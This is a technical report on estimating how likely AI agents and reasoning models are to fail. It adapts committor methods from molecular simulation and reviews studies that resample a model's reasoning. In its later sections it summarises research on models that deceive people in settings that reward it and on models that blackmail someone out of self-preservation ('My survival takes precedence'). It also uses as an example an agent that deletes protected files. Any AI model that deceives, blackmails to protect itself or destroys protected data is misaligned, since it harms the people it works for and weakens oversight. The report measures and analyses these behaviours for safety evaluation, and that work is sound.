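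### Why a better coordinate kept the memory

Next, Montero de Hijes and colleagues replaced *n* with the estimated committor and repeated the crossing test. The memory persisted, even though chemists often regard the committor as the best possible single coordinate. The first group still had longer intervals than the second, and across most of the range the difference was only slightly smaller than it had been for *n*.

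The paper suggests two causes. The networks may have had too little training data to closely approximate the best prediction that the chosen features allow. Or the features may leave out something that matters, in which case even a perfectly trained network would average over different committors. The second is plausible because the features describe only the nucleus and not the surrounding liquid, but the study's results aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

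A third possibility is that the networks' probabilities are right for every configuration and the leftover memory is only in the timing. As the previous section explained, even the exact committor can have memory in its timing, and the crossing test measures timing. The leftover memory therefore isn't evidence that the networks' probabilities are wrong.

One could launch many more trajectories from early and late configurations with the same predicted committor and compare the fractions that freeze. If the fractions agree, the remaining memory affects only timing. If they differ, retraining on many more outcomes with the same features would show whether the cause was too little data or inadequate features.

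### A benchmark that memory can satisfy by accident

Chemists want a way to validate a coordinate *x* with fewer launches. One common candidate uses transition paths, the stretches of trajectory that go from A to B, or from B to A, without returning to the state they started in. The quantity *p*(TP|*x*) is the probability that a trajectory now at *x* is on such a path.

For a system at equilibrium whose coordinate has neither memory nor inertia, this probability follows from the committor. Such a system looks the same backwards in time as forwards, so the chance that it last came from A equals the chance that it will next go to A, which is 1 − *q*. The probability that it is on a path from A to B is therefore (1 − *q*)*q*. The probability that it is on a path from B to A is the same, so the total is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at *q* = 1/2.

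If *x* instead pools configurations with different committors, the average becomes

*p*(TP|*x*) = 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2 Var(*q* | *x*),

where *p* is the projected committor at *x* (this step is worked out here). Any spread of committors lowers the value, so a peak of 1/2 looks like proof that there is no spread at the top of the barrier.

*Non-Markovianity increases transition path probability* (Brünig, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) shows that this proof depends on the absence of memory and inertia. In its simulations, a particle moves in a double well with friction that depends on its past velocities over a chosen memory time. With almost no memory, the peak of *p*(TP|*x*) is at the benchmark value of 1/2. As the memory time grows, the peak first drops below 1/2, then rises through 1/2 again once the memory is long. It finally approaches 1, because a particle with long memory that has started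 over the barrier tends to keep going.

This also seems to happen in simulations of a real protein, α3D. With the fraction of correctly formed contacts as the coordinate, the peak is close to 1/2. Yet the memory time is 3.3 microseconds, about as long as folding takes, and the protein reaches the top of the barrier much sooner than a memoryless model predicts.

The peak also depends on the details of the memory, and it fell when Brünig and colleagues made just 1% of the friction memoryless. An earlier study, in which the memoryless share was never below 2%, had concluded that memory always keeps the peak at or below 1/2. Both results come from models with a single memory time, and real molecules may have several. But one counterexample is enough to show that a value of 1/2 can't certify a coordinate. Reproducing the overall failure rate of its own logs can't certify a fitted chain either,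 because the chain would do so with or without memory.

### The cost of a longer lag time

A longer lag time reduces memory, but as Weare and Dinner point out, it also leaves fewer independent segments in the same data. The 208-microsecond Trp-cage simulation divides into 208,000 separate segments at a lag of 1 nanosecond, 2,080 at 100 nanoseconds and about 20 at 10 microseconds. Overlapping segments are more numerous, but they share most of their data and so add little independent information. If the data consist of many short trajectories, the lag also cannot exceed their length.

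Varying the lag is still a useful check. If the coordinate is Markovian and each segment stops when it first reaches an end, the computed committor shouldn't depend on the lag. A committor that keeps changing as the lag grows suggests memory, or too little data at the longer lags. One method tries to correct for memory so that a short lag is enough, and another from the same research group tries to make long lags safe to use.

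### Adding memory terms

Lorpaiboon and colleagues published the first method in 2023. It needs three operations:

- *S* replaces a quantity with its expected value one short lag later, stopping at an end if the run reaches one first.
- *P* averages a quantity over all full states that share a label.
- *Q* keeps the part that this averaging removes, so *Qf* = *f* − *Pf*.

Let *u* be a trial committor with one value per label, and let *r* = *Su* − *u* be the amount by which it breaks the one-step rule in each full state. A Markov model only requires the average violation to be zero at every label, *Pr* = 0. The corrected equation for the committor is

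*Pr* + *PSQr* + *PSQSQr* + … = 0.

Each further term needs segments that are one short lag longer.

The misleading-file example, calculated for this report, shows what the second term does. At "edit", the fitted value is 0.049. The violation is 0.01 − 0.049 = −0.039 for runs that read the clean file and 0.40 − 0.049 = +0.351 for runs that read the misleading one. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these cancel, so the Markov model shows no error. *Q* keeps the two values separate, and *S* carries each one back to the label it came from. The equation becomes 0.049 − *u* + 0.351 = 0 at "read misleading file" and 0.049 − *u* − 0.039 = 0 at "read clean file", which gives the correct values of *u*, 0.40 and 0.01 respectively.

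The calculation doesn't require observing the hidden part of the state. The second term is the difference between what the log contains two steps after a label and what the one-step chain predicts, and both come from counts. But the value at "edit" stays at 0.049 because the two kinds of run still share that label.

Lorpaiboon and colleagues tested the method on a particle in a landscape with three valleys, where they could compute exact answers. They used 64 coarse squares as states and estimated the inverse rate of crossing from A to B, which is about 57 in the model's units. Without memory terms, the estimate converged at a lag of about 10. When they divided each segment into ten short lags and used all the terms, it converged at a lag of about 0.05, and the error in the committor also fell.

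The second test used AIB₉, a chain of nine amino acids that flips between a left-handed and a right-handed helix. The estimates used 6,910 trajectories of 20 nanoseconds each, and the reference values came from 20 much longer trajectories. With 18 coarse states, the corrected estimate of the inverse rate entered the reference range of 50 to 60 nanoseconds at a lag of about 0.05 nanoseconds, compared with about 0.5 nanoseconds without correction. But the paper reports only limited improvement for the committors of AIB₉. That is discouraging for anyone who mainly wants failure probabilities, because the tenfold reduction in lag applies to rates and waiting times.

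The correction can also overshoot. In the three-valley test, the estimate rose above the true value before settling, and someone who stopped at the peak might have mistaken it for convergence. If the total segment length is too short, adding more terms within it still leaves a fixed error. The method assumes that the full process is Markovian, follows the same rules at all times and can eventually reach every state from any starting point. It also assumes that the coarse states capture most of the slow behaviour, so that the part the method still leaves out is small.

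### An exact formula for long lags

Some methods find the committor by minimising a formula. For a trial committor *u* and a lag time τ, the older version is

*L*(*u*) = E[(*u*(*X*<sub>τ</sub>) − *u*(*X*<sub>0</sub>))²] / 2τ,

where *X*<sub>0</sub> and *X*<sub>τ</sub> are the states at the start and end of a segment. The exact committor minimises this when the lag is a single time step. In 2025, Lorpaiboon and colleagues showed that it doesn't do so for longer lags. A long segment can enter A, leave again and finish somewhere else, and the formula ignores the visit. When the lag is very long, the start and end are almost unrelated, and the best *u* is nearly the same number everywhere between A and B.

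Their replacement accounts for those visits. In the simpler form that Weare and Dinner give, one cuts each segment at every recorded moment when the molecule is in A or B, and adds up the squared changes over the pieces:

*L*(*u*) = E[Σ (change in *u* over one piece)²] / 2τ.

Suppose a segment starts where *u* = 0.3, touches A, where *u* = 0, and ends where *u* = 0.6. The segment contributes (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 to the older formula and 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 to the new one. The exact committor minimises the new formula at any lag, and the minimum value is the rate of transitions between A and B.

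The researchers trained neural networks with both formulas on AIB₉, Trp-cage and villin (a protein fragment of 35 amino acids). The table gives the estimated mean squared error of the committors for Trp-cage and villin, with backbone angles as inputs.

| Protein | Lag time | Older formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trp-cage | 1 ns | 0.0034 | 0.0029 |
| Trp-cage | 100 ns | 0.0011 | 0.00065 |
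| Trp-cage | 10 µs | 0.10 | 0.00077 |
| Villin | 1 ns | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| Villin | 100 ns | 0.0076 | 0.0033 |
| Villin | 10 µs | 0.067 | 0.0035 |

At the longest lag, the new formula reduces the error by a factor of about 130 for Trp-cage and 19 for villin, mostly because the older formula is so inaccurate there. When each formula is used at its best lag, the errors are 0.0011 and 0.00065 for Trp-cage, and 0.0025 and 0.0023 for villin. In practice, the new formula makes a poor choice of lag far less harmful. For villin, the shortest lag gave the best committors even with the new formula.

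Estimates of transition rates improved more with the longer lag. In the Trp-cage simulation, transitions occur at a rate of 0.077 per microsecond. With the same inputs, the new formula gave 0.40 at a lag of 1 nanosecond, 0.085 at 100 nanoseconds and 0.077 at 10 microseconds, while the older formula gave 0.0089 at 10 microseconds.

Both formulas need data from equilibrium to learn a committor. They also need detailed balance, which means that at equilibrium the system moves from any state *x* to any state *y* as often as from *y* to *x*. Agents don't satisfy detailed balance, and the misleading-file example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose we have complete runs, know the exact history at every step, and use a lag of one step, so that neither coarse labels nor long lags can cause error. Minimising the average squared change then gives a failure probability of 0.17 just after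 the misleading file and 0.28 at the following edit (calculated here). The correct value is 0.40 at both points. The error arises because minimising the squared change moves the estimate at each step towards the estimates before it as well as those after it. With detailed balance these two effects agree, but in a run that only moves forward, the earlier steps move the estimate towards the overall average.

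### Which results carry over to agents

Agent runs have no equilibrium, and they lack detailed balance because a transcript grows and a deleted file rarely comes back by itself. This rules out the variational formula and the 1/2 benchmark, but not fitted chains or memory terms. Weare and Dinner's list of methods that work without reversibility and with any mix of starting points includes ordinary fitted chains that stop at the ends and a generalisation of those chains. The memory terms extend that generalisation.

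Stationarity fails in a more limited way. The probabilities of the next step stay fixed given the full history, but they can change during a run given only a label, because an edit at step 5 usually follows a different context from an edit at step 95. Logs that span a model update mix two processes, and no choice of lag time corrects for that.

The largest practical difference between molecules and agents is that a molecule repeatedly returns to similar configurations, which lets chemists learn a committor from one outcome per configuration. Full agent histories almost never recur, but labels do, and the ice-nucleation test requires only that. A safety team could group visits to "edit" by whether they are the first, second or third in their run, and compare how often the runs later fail. A difference would show that the label omits something relevant to failure, although this could simply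 be the shrinking budget. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the label is sufficient, since some other part of the history could still matter.

The rule that a trajectory stops when it reaches an end state also holds for any process, so a segment that includes the deletion of a protected file must count as a failure, whatever the agent does afterwards.

To score their committor estimates without knowing the true values, Lorpaiboon and colleagues needed two independent outcomes for each configuration. They used the end state that the trajectory reached next and the one it had last visited, which reversibility allowed them to treat as two draws. For an agent, we can use two continuations from the same saved point instead, since its past cannot replace a second draw of its future. Weare and Dinner describe a similar method that uses two trajectories to train a network.

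Let *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ be the outcomes of the two continuations (1 for failure, 0 otherwise), and let *r* be a prediction made beforehand. The expected value of (*r* − *Y*₁)(*r* − *Y*₂) is exactly (*r* − *q*)², where *q* is the prefix committor at that point. Averaging the product over many saved points estimates the prediction's mean squared error, even though no single committor is known. For the prediction of 0.049 at "edit", this error would be about 0.0137, which is the grouping term that can't be measured by counting outcomes in ordinary logs. Like any resampling, the method requires a restartable environment. It also needs enough saved points to average out the noise when failures are rare.

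## Resampling continuations of a model's own text

When a language model reasons in plain text, without tools, nearly all of its history is in the context, so researchers can save its state by saving the text and restart from it as many times as their compute allows. With tools, they must also return the environment to its earlier state, which is harder. Most direct estimates of prefix committors come from reasoning traces, the text a model writes before answering.

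Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They resampled at individual tokens on seven tasks and found many tokens, including some punctuation marks, after which the outcomes changed sharply.

### The estimator

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the exact context prefix, including the instructions and everything the model has written so far.
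2. Sample *N* independent continuations with the original decoding settings and the budget that the original run had left.
3. Grade each ending 1 for failure and 0 otherwise.
4. Report the average grade, which is the failing fraction.

Each grade is 1 with probability *q*(*h*) by the definition of the committor, so the expected value of the average is exactly *q*(*h*), even if *N* is 1. This holds without assuming that any label is Markov or that the continuations are similar to each other.

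The continuations need the same sampling settings as the model whose committor they estimate. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, so continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.5 estimate the committor of a model that runs at 0.5, whatever temperature produced the prefix. Shortcuts in the sampling can also affect the estimate. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) continues separately from every next token with a probability of at least 5% and weights the results by those probabilities. This works well for common answers, but it would miss a rare failure that begins with an unlikely token.

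The estimate also depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of safe endings, then at *q* = 0.001 the expected fraction flagged as failures is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.011, which is about eleven times the true value. Running more continuations reduces the variance of the estimate but not this bias.

### How many continuations

The standard error given earlier is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*), so a relative standard error of 10% requires *N* = 100(1 − *q*)/*q* continuations, or about 100,000 when *q* = 0.001.

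If no continuation fails, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, which doesn't show how large *q* could plausibly be. A better approach is to find the largest *q* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Solving (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05 gives *q* ≈ 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table uses the exact solution, which is somewhat lower than 3/*N* when *N* is small.

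| Continuations | Standard error at *q* = 0.5 | 95% upper bound on *q* after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

Published studies mostly use between 4 and 100 continuations per prefix. That is enough to follow an outcome that happens often, but it can't distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from zero. (Splitting is a cheaper way to estimate very rare failures.)

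Bigelow, Zur and colleagues checked that real continuations behave as the formula predicts. For two multiple-choice questions, they sampled 1,000 continuations for each candidate token, split them into separate subsets and compared the answer distributions. The disagreement between subsets shrank almost exactly as 1/√*N*. With many continuations, the curve of answer probabilities along a trace was smooth except for abrupt changes at a few points, whereas with 20 it fluctuated along the whole trace. Much of the step-to-step variation in small-sample plots is therefore sampling noise.

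### The cost of following a whole trace

Estimating the committor at every position is far more expensive than estimating it once. In a trace of *T* tokens, a continuation from position *t* needs about *T* − *t* more tokens, if continuations are on average as long as the original. With *N* continuations from each position, the total is

*N*[(*T* − 1) + (*T* − 2) + … + 0] = *NT*(*T* − 1)/2 ≈ *NT*²/2.

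With *N* = 64, a trace of 1,000 tokens requires generating 32 million tokens, and one of 10,000 requires 3.2 billion. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and reports that 1,610 traces used 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors. This was about half an hour per trace for grade-school arithmetic and seven and a half hours per trace for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

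The simplest saving is to skip positions. Resampling at every sixteenth token divides the cost by sixteen, but can step over the change of interest. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues found that near abrupt changes, with 30 continuations, the error rose from 0.067 to 0.159 when the spacing went from 4 tokens to 16. (The error here is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and reference answer probabilities.)

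They also tried a method that looks for abrupt changes and averages neighbouring estimates between them. At a spacing of four tokens, this improved the estimates as much as multiplying the number of continuations by 5 when there were 5 per token, and by 3.3 when there were 30. At the largest changes, it was slightly worse than the raw estimates, and its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. Averaging replaces the committor of one prefix with an average over several, so it helps only where the committor is nearly constant.

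A third option is binary search, which Merrill and Srivastava (2026) use in *The Point of No Return* to find an early sentence in a trace that ended in deception after which more than half the continuations are deceptive. They then evaluate eight more prefixes, each time halving the interval over which the share of deceptive continuations rises most. This takes 14 or 15 prefixes per trace, whereas a full scan would take 43 to 70. Binary search finds the earliest crossing reliably only if the probability of deception crosses one half once, and in some traces it does so repeatedly.

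### Four studies of reasoning traces

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probabilities of all the possible answers as a trace grows. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resamples sentences to find which ones affect a model's decision.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Where it resamples | Continuations per point |
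|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | 7, up to 8 billion parameters | 230 mathematics problems | every token | 64 |
| Merrill and Srivastava | 4 reasoning models, 7 to 20 billion | 5 settings that reward deception | 14–15 sentence ends per trace | 50 |
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | 16, from 1.5 to 34 billion | 4 sets of mathematics and science questions | every 16 tokens | 16 |
| Macar and colleagues | 4 reasoning models, 32 billion and larger | 20 blackmail traces per model | every sentence | 100 |

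Ko and colleagues looked for single tokens at which the probability of a right answer drops sharply. This probability is 1 − *q* if a wrong answer counts as failure. They flagged a token when the estimated probability fell by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors of the difference, which means a fall of at least 0.18. They found 709 "cliff tokens" in 358 of the 1,610 traces. In one trace, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3 while factorising 1,092, and most continuations from there gave wrong answers.

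They then took the 242 wrong traces that contained a cliff token and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on the arithmetic problems, 60% of continuations from before the token succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. With the token deleted, every trace had at least one success in 64 continuations, compared with an average of 86% of traces with the token kept. The perfect score was to be expected, because the test can flag a token only if the success estimate before it was at least 0.18, and 64 attempts at that rate almost never all fail.

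Of the 358 traces with at least one cliff token, 116 still reached the right answer. In one trace by Qwen3-4B, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic. Neither fall occurred at the arithmetic error itself.

On AIME 2025, the original traces could use up to 8,192 tokens, but the continuations could use only 4,096. Estimates made early in a trace therefore describe the model with a smaller token budget than it had in the original run.

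Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues classify traces by the leading answer at each checkpoint. Among wrong traces, for example, they separate those in which the correct answer never led from those in which it led at first and then lost the lead. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these patterns. The most accurate combinations of model and task (79% on average) changed their leading answer less often than others on the same task, and settled on a final answer earlier. But differences between traces from the same model on the same task still accounted for about 64% of the variance in when an answer became settled (calculated here from the published components).

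The other two studies examine outcomes closer to what a safety team would worry about. Merrill and Srivastava built five settings in which a model can gain by misleading someone, though nobody tells it to: a card game, directions through a maze, investment advice, used-car sales and salary negotiation. A program grades each ending by comparing it with facts hidden from the other party, such as the cards actually played. This avoids human judgement, but the program can still make grading errors. In the maze, it counts any recommended move off the shortest path as deceptive, even if the model was only confused.

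The full dataset has 100,000 traces, half deceptive and half honest, and took about 91.5 billion generated tokens. Merrill and Srivastava call a sentence a deceptive commitment juncture if adding it raises the estimated probability of deception by more than 0.3. The share of deceptive traces in which the search found one ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B. These sentences came, on average, somewhat past the middle of the reasoning.

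Macar and colleagues studied traces in which a model had the chance to blackmail someone and did so. The model may repeat the content of a removed sentence a few lines later, so they resampled repeatedly until that content stayed out of the trace, and counted the interventions this took. A second language model graded the continuations. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence", disappeared after about one to four interventions, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that formed the plan to blackmail had more effect.

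The first of those findings seems more secure than the second. To measure a sentence's effect, the method keeps only continuations in which the sentence's content never reappears. If a continuation never mentions the blackmail plan again, the model has dropped the plan, so keeping only these continuations partly selects for the outcome. The estimated effect of plan sentences may therefore be too large.

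Two other experiments in the same paper show that influence can also build up without a turning point. In the first, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts hinted at a wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, moved the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. As they moved more sentences, the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually.

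In the second experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate. For each résumé and candidate name, they generated 500 traces, sampled one continuation from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. One continuation gives a noisy estimate for its prefix, but the average over many is unbiased. The result is the average effect of a kind of sentence, such as a remark that the candidate is overqualified. Like a projected committor, this average may not match the effect in any particular trace.

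### A fresh start as the control

A high success rate from a prefix is often taken as evidence that the reasoning in that prefix enabled the solution. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this interpretation by measuring how often the model succeeds if it starts over with the same total number of tokens.

Bulut ran two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems chosen for intermediate difficulty, giving 178 problem-model pairs. He cut each trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each point, with 1,024 tokens for further reasoning. He defined an apparent breakthrough as the first point where at least three of the four continuations succeeded, provided that at least three also succeeded at the next point.

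For the control, he ran four fresh attempts at each of four budgets between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens and interpolated between them. The advantage of a prefix of length *t* is then

success rate of its continuations − success rate of a fresh start with *t* + 1,024 tokens.

Only three of the 178 combinations had a breakthrough with an advantage of at least 0.5. In two of those, a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens also solved the problem reliably. In the third, the prefix seemed to help in a way that a fresh attempt with a modest token budget could not.

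Most of the other apparent breakthroughs came from the token budget. Every continuation had 1,024 tokens, so a 4,096-token prefix and its continuation together allowed five times as much reasoning as a fresh attempt. In Bulut's first batch of problems, Ministral-3 seemed to have breakthroughs midway through its traces. When he raised the continuation budget to 4,096 tokens, it solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. For Gemma-4, problem difficulty explained more than the budget did. In 81 of 89 cases, it either solved the problem from the first 16 tokens onwards or did not solve it at all, and a larger budget hardly improved its fresh attempts.

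In 13 cases, Ministral-3 reached the threshold only at the last point tested. Nine of these allowed an exact comparison at the same total budget, and continuing the prefix beat a fresh start every time, with a median advantage of 0.31. But fresh starts with the largest budget reached the threshold in 11 of the 13 cases, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens and seldom made an otherwise unreachable answer reachable. The exact proportions come from only two small models and four attempts per point, but the control can be applied to any model.

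None of this makes the estimated probabilities wrong. If nearly all continuations from a prefix succeed with 1,024 tokens left, the success probability of that prefix with that budget is high. But that doesn't show that the prefix caused the success. The remaining budget is part of the full history, and the problem is the same in every prefix, so either can produce a high value on its own.

The same distinction matters for failures. Suppose an agent halfway through a task has a failure probability of 0.30. An operator needs that number, whatever its cause, to decide whether to let the agent continue, but deciding whether to restart it also requires comparing the number with the failure probability of a fresh run. If that is also 0.30, the task itself is dangerous and a restart won't help.

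The control matters less for sudden changes between neighbouring prefixes. A single token barely changes the remaining budget and doesn't change the problem, so neither can explain a real fall of 0.37 at one token. But Ko and colleagues compared only continuing from before a cliff token with continuing from after it. They didn't compare either with starting again, so their experiment doesn't show that the rest of the prefix was worth keeping. The control matters more for the results of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, who limited generation to 600 tokens. If each continuation gets a new allowance, a correct answer could become the leading answer late in a trace simply because the remaining work now fits within the limit.

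### Why the largest jump is exaggerated

To locate a turning point, researchers usually estimate the committor at many positions and pick the largest change. This also favours positions where noise pushed the estimates apart. Suppose the failure probability stays at 0.5 throughout a trace, and we estimate it at 50 positions with 50 continuations each. The difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 0.10, so noise alone will typically make the largest of the 49 rises a little over 0.2 (calculated here).

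The remedy is to use the first set of continuations only to choose the position, and then sample new ones from the prefixes just before and just after it. The noise in the new continuations is independent of that choice, so the difference between the committors estimated from them is an unbiased estimate of the change at that position. With 500 new continuations per prefix, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.03. This takes little extra compute because only two prefixes are resampled.

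Ko and colleagues did this for the first cliff token in each wrong trace. The test only flags falls of 0.18 or more, but with new continuations the average fall was below 0.18 in 10 of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark that had such traces. Across all 242 traces, the average fall was about 0.23, so cliff tokens do matter on average, but much more in some models than in others.

The one-step rule from the start of the report helps to explain why. Suppose a token has probability *p*, the success probability after it is *s*, and the average success probability after the alternatives is *s*′. The success probability before it is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*s*′, so the fall at this token is

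(1 − *p*)(*s*′ − *s*),

which can't exceed 1 − *p*. If the model was at least 99% certain to write the token, the fall is at most 0.01.

Yet Ko and colleagues class 29% of their cliff tokens as "deterministic", meaning that the model gave them a probability above 99%. These tokens cannot have caused real falls of 0.18. The software might have split some of the saved text into different tokens when reading it back, but sampling noise is a simpler explanation. When the true success probability stays at 0.5, the test flags about three tokens in every thousand by chance, so a long trace is likely to contain false flags.

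If noise causes the falls on retesting, they should be smaller in models with more deterministic cliffs, and they are. The table shows our averages of the published results for each model, weighted by number of traces.

| Model | Share of cliff tokens that are deterministic | Average fall with new continuations | Wrong traces retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 0.13 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45% | 0.13 | 24 |
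| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 0.11 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 0.19 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 0.31 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 0.29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 0.27 | 53 |

Ko and colleagues interpret the larger share of deterministic cliffs in larger models as a shift from random sampling errors to errors the model is sure to make. The bound suggests that the share could also be larger because larger models have fewer real cliffs, so false alarms make up more of the total. Noise should also cause false alarms at tokens the model was less sure of. If it does so equally often, around 40% of the 709 cliff tokens are false alarms, though this is a rough estimate.

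Merrill and Srivastava's threshold of 0.3 is stricter, at roughly three standard errors of the difference, so a sentence that doesn't change the probability will rarely exceed it. But a sentence that truly raises the probability by 0.2 can exceed it about one time in six. Because small changes are much more common than large ones, the changes reported at some junctures are probably exaggerated.

They count junctures from the same estimates that located them. Their check on sample size draws 50 continuations from a pool of 100 and compares the result with the whole pool. The average error is 0.033, but because the 50 are part of the 100 and share their noise, the error relative to the true committor should be larger by a factor of √2, or about 0.047. For the same reason, the check can't show how many junctures would still appear under new sampling. A test with human readers gives some independent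 support: a majority predicted deception for 26% of excerpts that stopped just before the juncture, and for 79% of those that included it. This suggests that the sentences express a decision, although it doesn't measure the size of the jump.

The classifications by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues are more sensitive to noise because they use only 16 continuations per checkpoint. If two answers stayed exactly tied at 50% for a whole trace, the measured leading answer would still change at about 64% of the steps (calculated here), because their definition counts moving into or out of a tie as a change. Traces with more checkpoints are also more likely to match, by chance, any pattern that requires the correct answer to lead "at some point". They compute the classifications from the same 16 continuations, so noise accounts for an unknown part of the differences between traces.

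Macar and colleagues rely less on individual peaks because their main results average over sentence categories. When they tested the effect of inserting new sentences, they first chose the five positions with the largest estimated importance in each trace, but they report similar results for random positions.

Bulut had the smallest samples and took the most explicit precautions. With four continuations, a prefix whose true success rate is 0.5 has a 31% chance of producing at least three successes. He therefore sampled four more continuations for candidates that reached the threshold only at the final point, and required six successes out of eight. This confirmed 13 of 16 candidates for one model and rejected the only candidate for the other. The eight results include the four that led to the selection, so some upward bias remains. He also ran four more attempts for each of 148 measurements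 that had given one to three successes out of four. In 58% of these, the new attempts alone again gave one to three successes, which suggests that many of these intermediate probabilities are real.

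## Resuming tool-using agents and replaying deployment traffic

An agent that uses tools changes things outside its context, so new continuations from a prefix estimate that prefix's committor only if everything the agent changed is first restored to its state at the end of the prefix.

### What an exact restart requires

An exact restart brings back the full history, including the context and the remaining budget. For an agent halfway through repairing a shop's stock system, we also need:

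- the files, including temporary ones and any that version control ignores
- running processes, such as a web server that the agent started, with the contents of their memory
- databases and caches
- outside services, such as an inbox or a payment provider, in the condition the agent left them
- the clock, because logins expire and scheduled jobs start at set times
- stored memory, without anything the agent wrote after the chosen point
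- the same agent software, down to the code that assembles the context.

The last requirement is easy to miss. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in Inspect, a software framework for evaluating models. When Inspect reloaded saved conversations, it inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Only the raw requests to the model showed the tags, so the restart would have looked exact to anyone reading the saved conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when asked who had written the messages, and removing the tags changed its answers.

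Each continuation must draw new random numbers for its tokens, or all the continuations will be identical. Whether to redraw the environment's randomness depends on what has already happened. Once a game of Minesweeper has placed its mines, their positions are part of the full history, even though the player can't see them. Restoring the board with the same mines gives the prefix committor, while drawing new positions that fit the visible numbers gives the committor averaged over all the boards the player could be facing.

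### Snapshots and replayed actions

To restore an environment, we can either load a snapshot, which is a saved copy of its state, or use replay, which resets the environment to the start and repeats the recorded actions.

*Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses both snapshots and replay. Its system, ReTRAIL, trains a small language model to abandon an unpromising line of action, return to an earlier state and try something else. Minesweeper and Sokoban (a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good) can save their state as data, so ReTRAIL uses snapshots there. The engines behind ALFWorld and ScienceWorld have no general snapshot function, so ReTRAIL resets the task and replays the actions up to the chosen point.

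Ye and colleagues note that replay requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result (deterministic transitions) and that outside state can be reset. If each action has a 1% chance of giving a different result when repeated, a replay of 50 actions matches the record only 61% of the time. Researchers can discard replays that visibly differ, but the rest may still differ in ways the transcript doesn't show, such as whether a backup ran overnight. The continuations then give only an average over the hidden states, as with the redrawn mines.

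Irreversible actions are a worse problem for replay. If the agent sent an email, replaying the action sends a second one. Restoring a snapshot avoids the duplicate but can't unsend the original, because the recipient's inbox is on another machine. If the snapshot predates the email, the restored agent might find a reply to a message that isn't in its history.

ReTRAIL doesn't make an exact restart even when it restores the environment perfectly, because it is meant to do better on the second attempt. Before going back, the model writes a short reflection on the abandoned attempt, and this reflection stays in its context. In ALFWorld, the software also rebuilds the conversation from the restored observation, the available commands and the reflections, instead of restoring the earlier messages. Going back doesn't reset the overall limit of 60 model calls. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that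 the continuations they compare from one state may therefore differ in their reflections and remaining budget.

One ReTRAIL experiment gives some idea of how much the added text matters. With up to three attempts, ReTRAIL solved 95.3% of Minesweeper games, but only 69.7% when the raw record of the abandoned moves replaced the reflection. In Sokoban the figures were 93.7% and 87.2%. These figures compare whole systems over several attempts, so they don't measure the effect of the context at any single restored state. But the Minesweeper result makes sense, because a player that has hit a mine and gone back can write down where the mine is, which makes it much less likely to lose from the same board than it was the first time.

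### Restoring the machine without the context

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, restore much more of the environment and much less of the context. As a coding agent works, their system takes full snapshots of its machine, including files, installed packages, databases and running services. If the attempt fails, the system restores a promising snapshot and starts a new agent there with a fresh context. (The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Graviet works at Daytona, the company whose snapshots it tests.)

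The full history consists of the context *c*, the rest of the environment and stored memory *e*, and the remaining budget *b*. The old run's prefix committor is *q*(*c*, *e*, *b*), but this system samples *q*(*c*₀, *e*, *b*′), where *c*₀ is the fresh context and *b*′ is the budget the new agent receives. The success rate of the new agents is therefore not one minus the old run's prefix committor.

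The two can differ in either direction. Suppose an agent has read the misleading file from the earlier example and so has a failure probability of 0.40. If we restore only the machine and the new agent opens that file half the time, its failure probability is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.205, about half the correct value. If the old context had instead contained a tool result showing that a folder was still in use, losing that result could make the new agent more likely to delete the folder.

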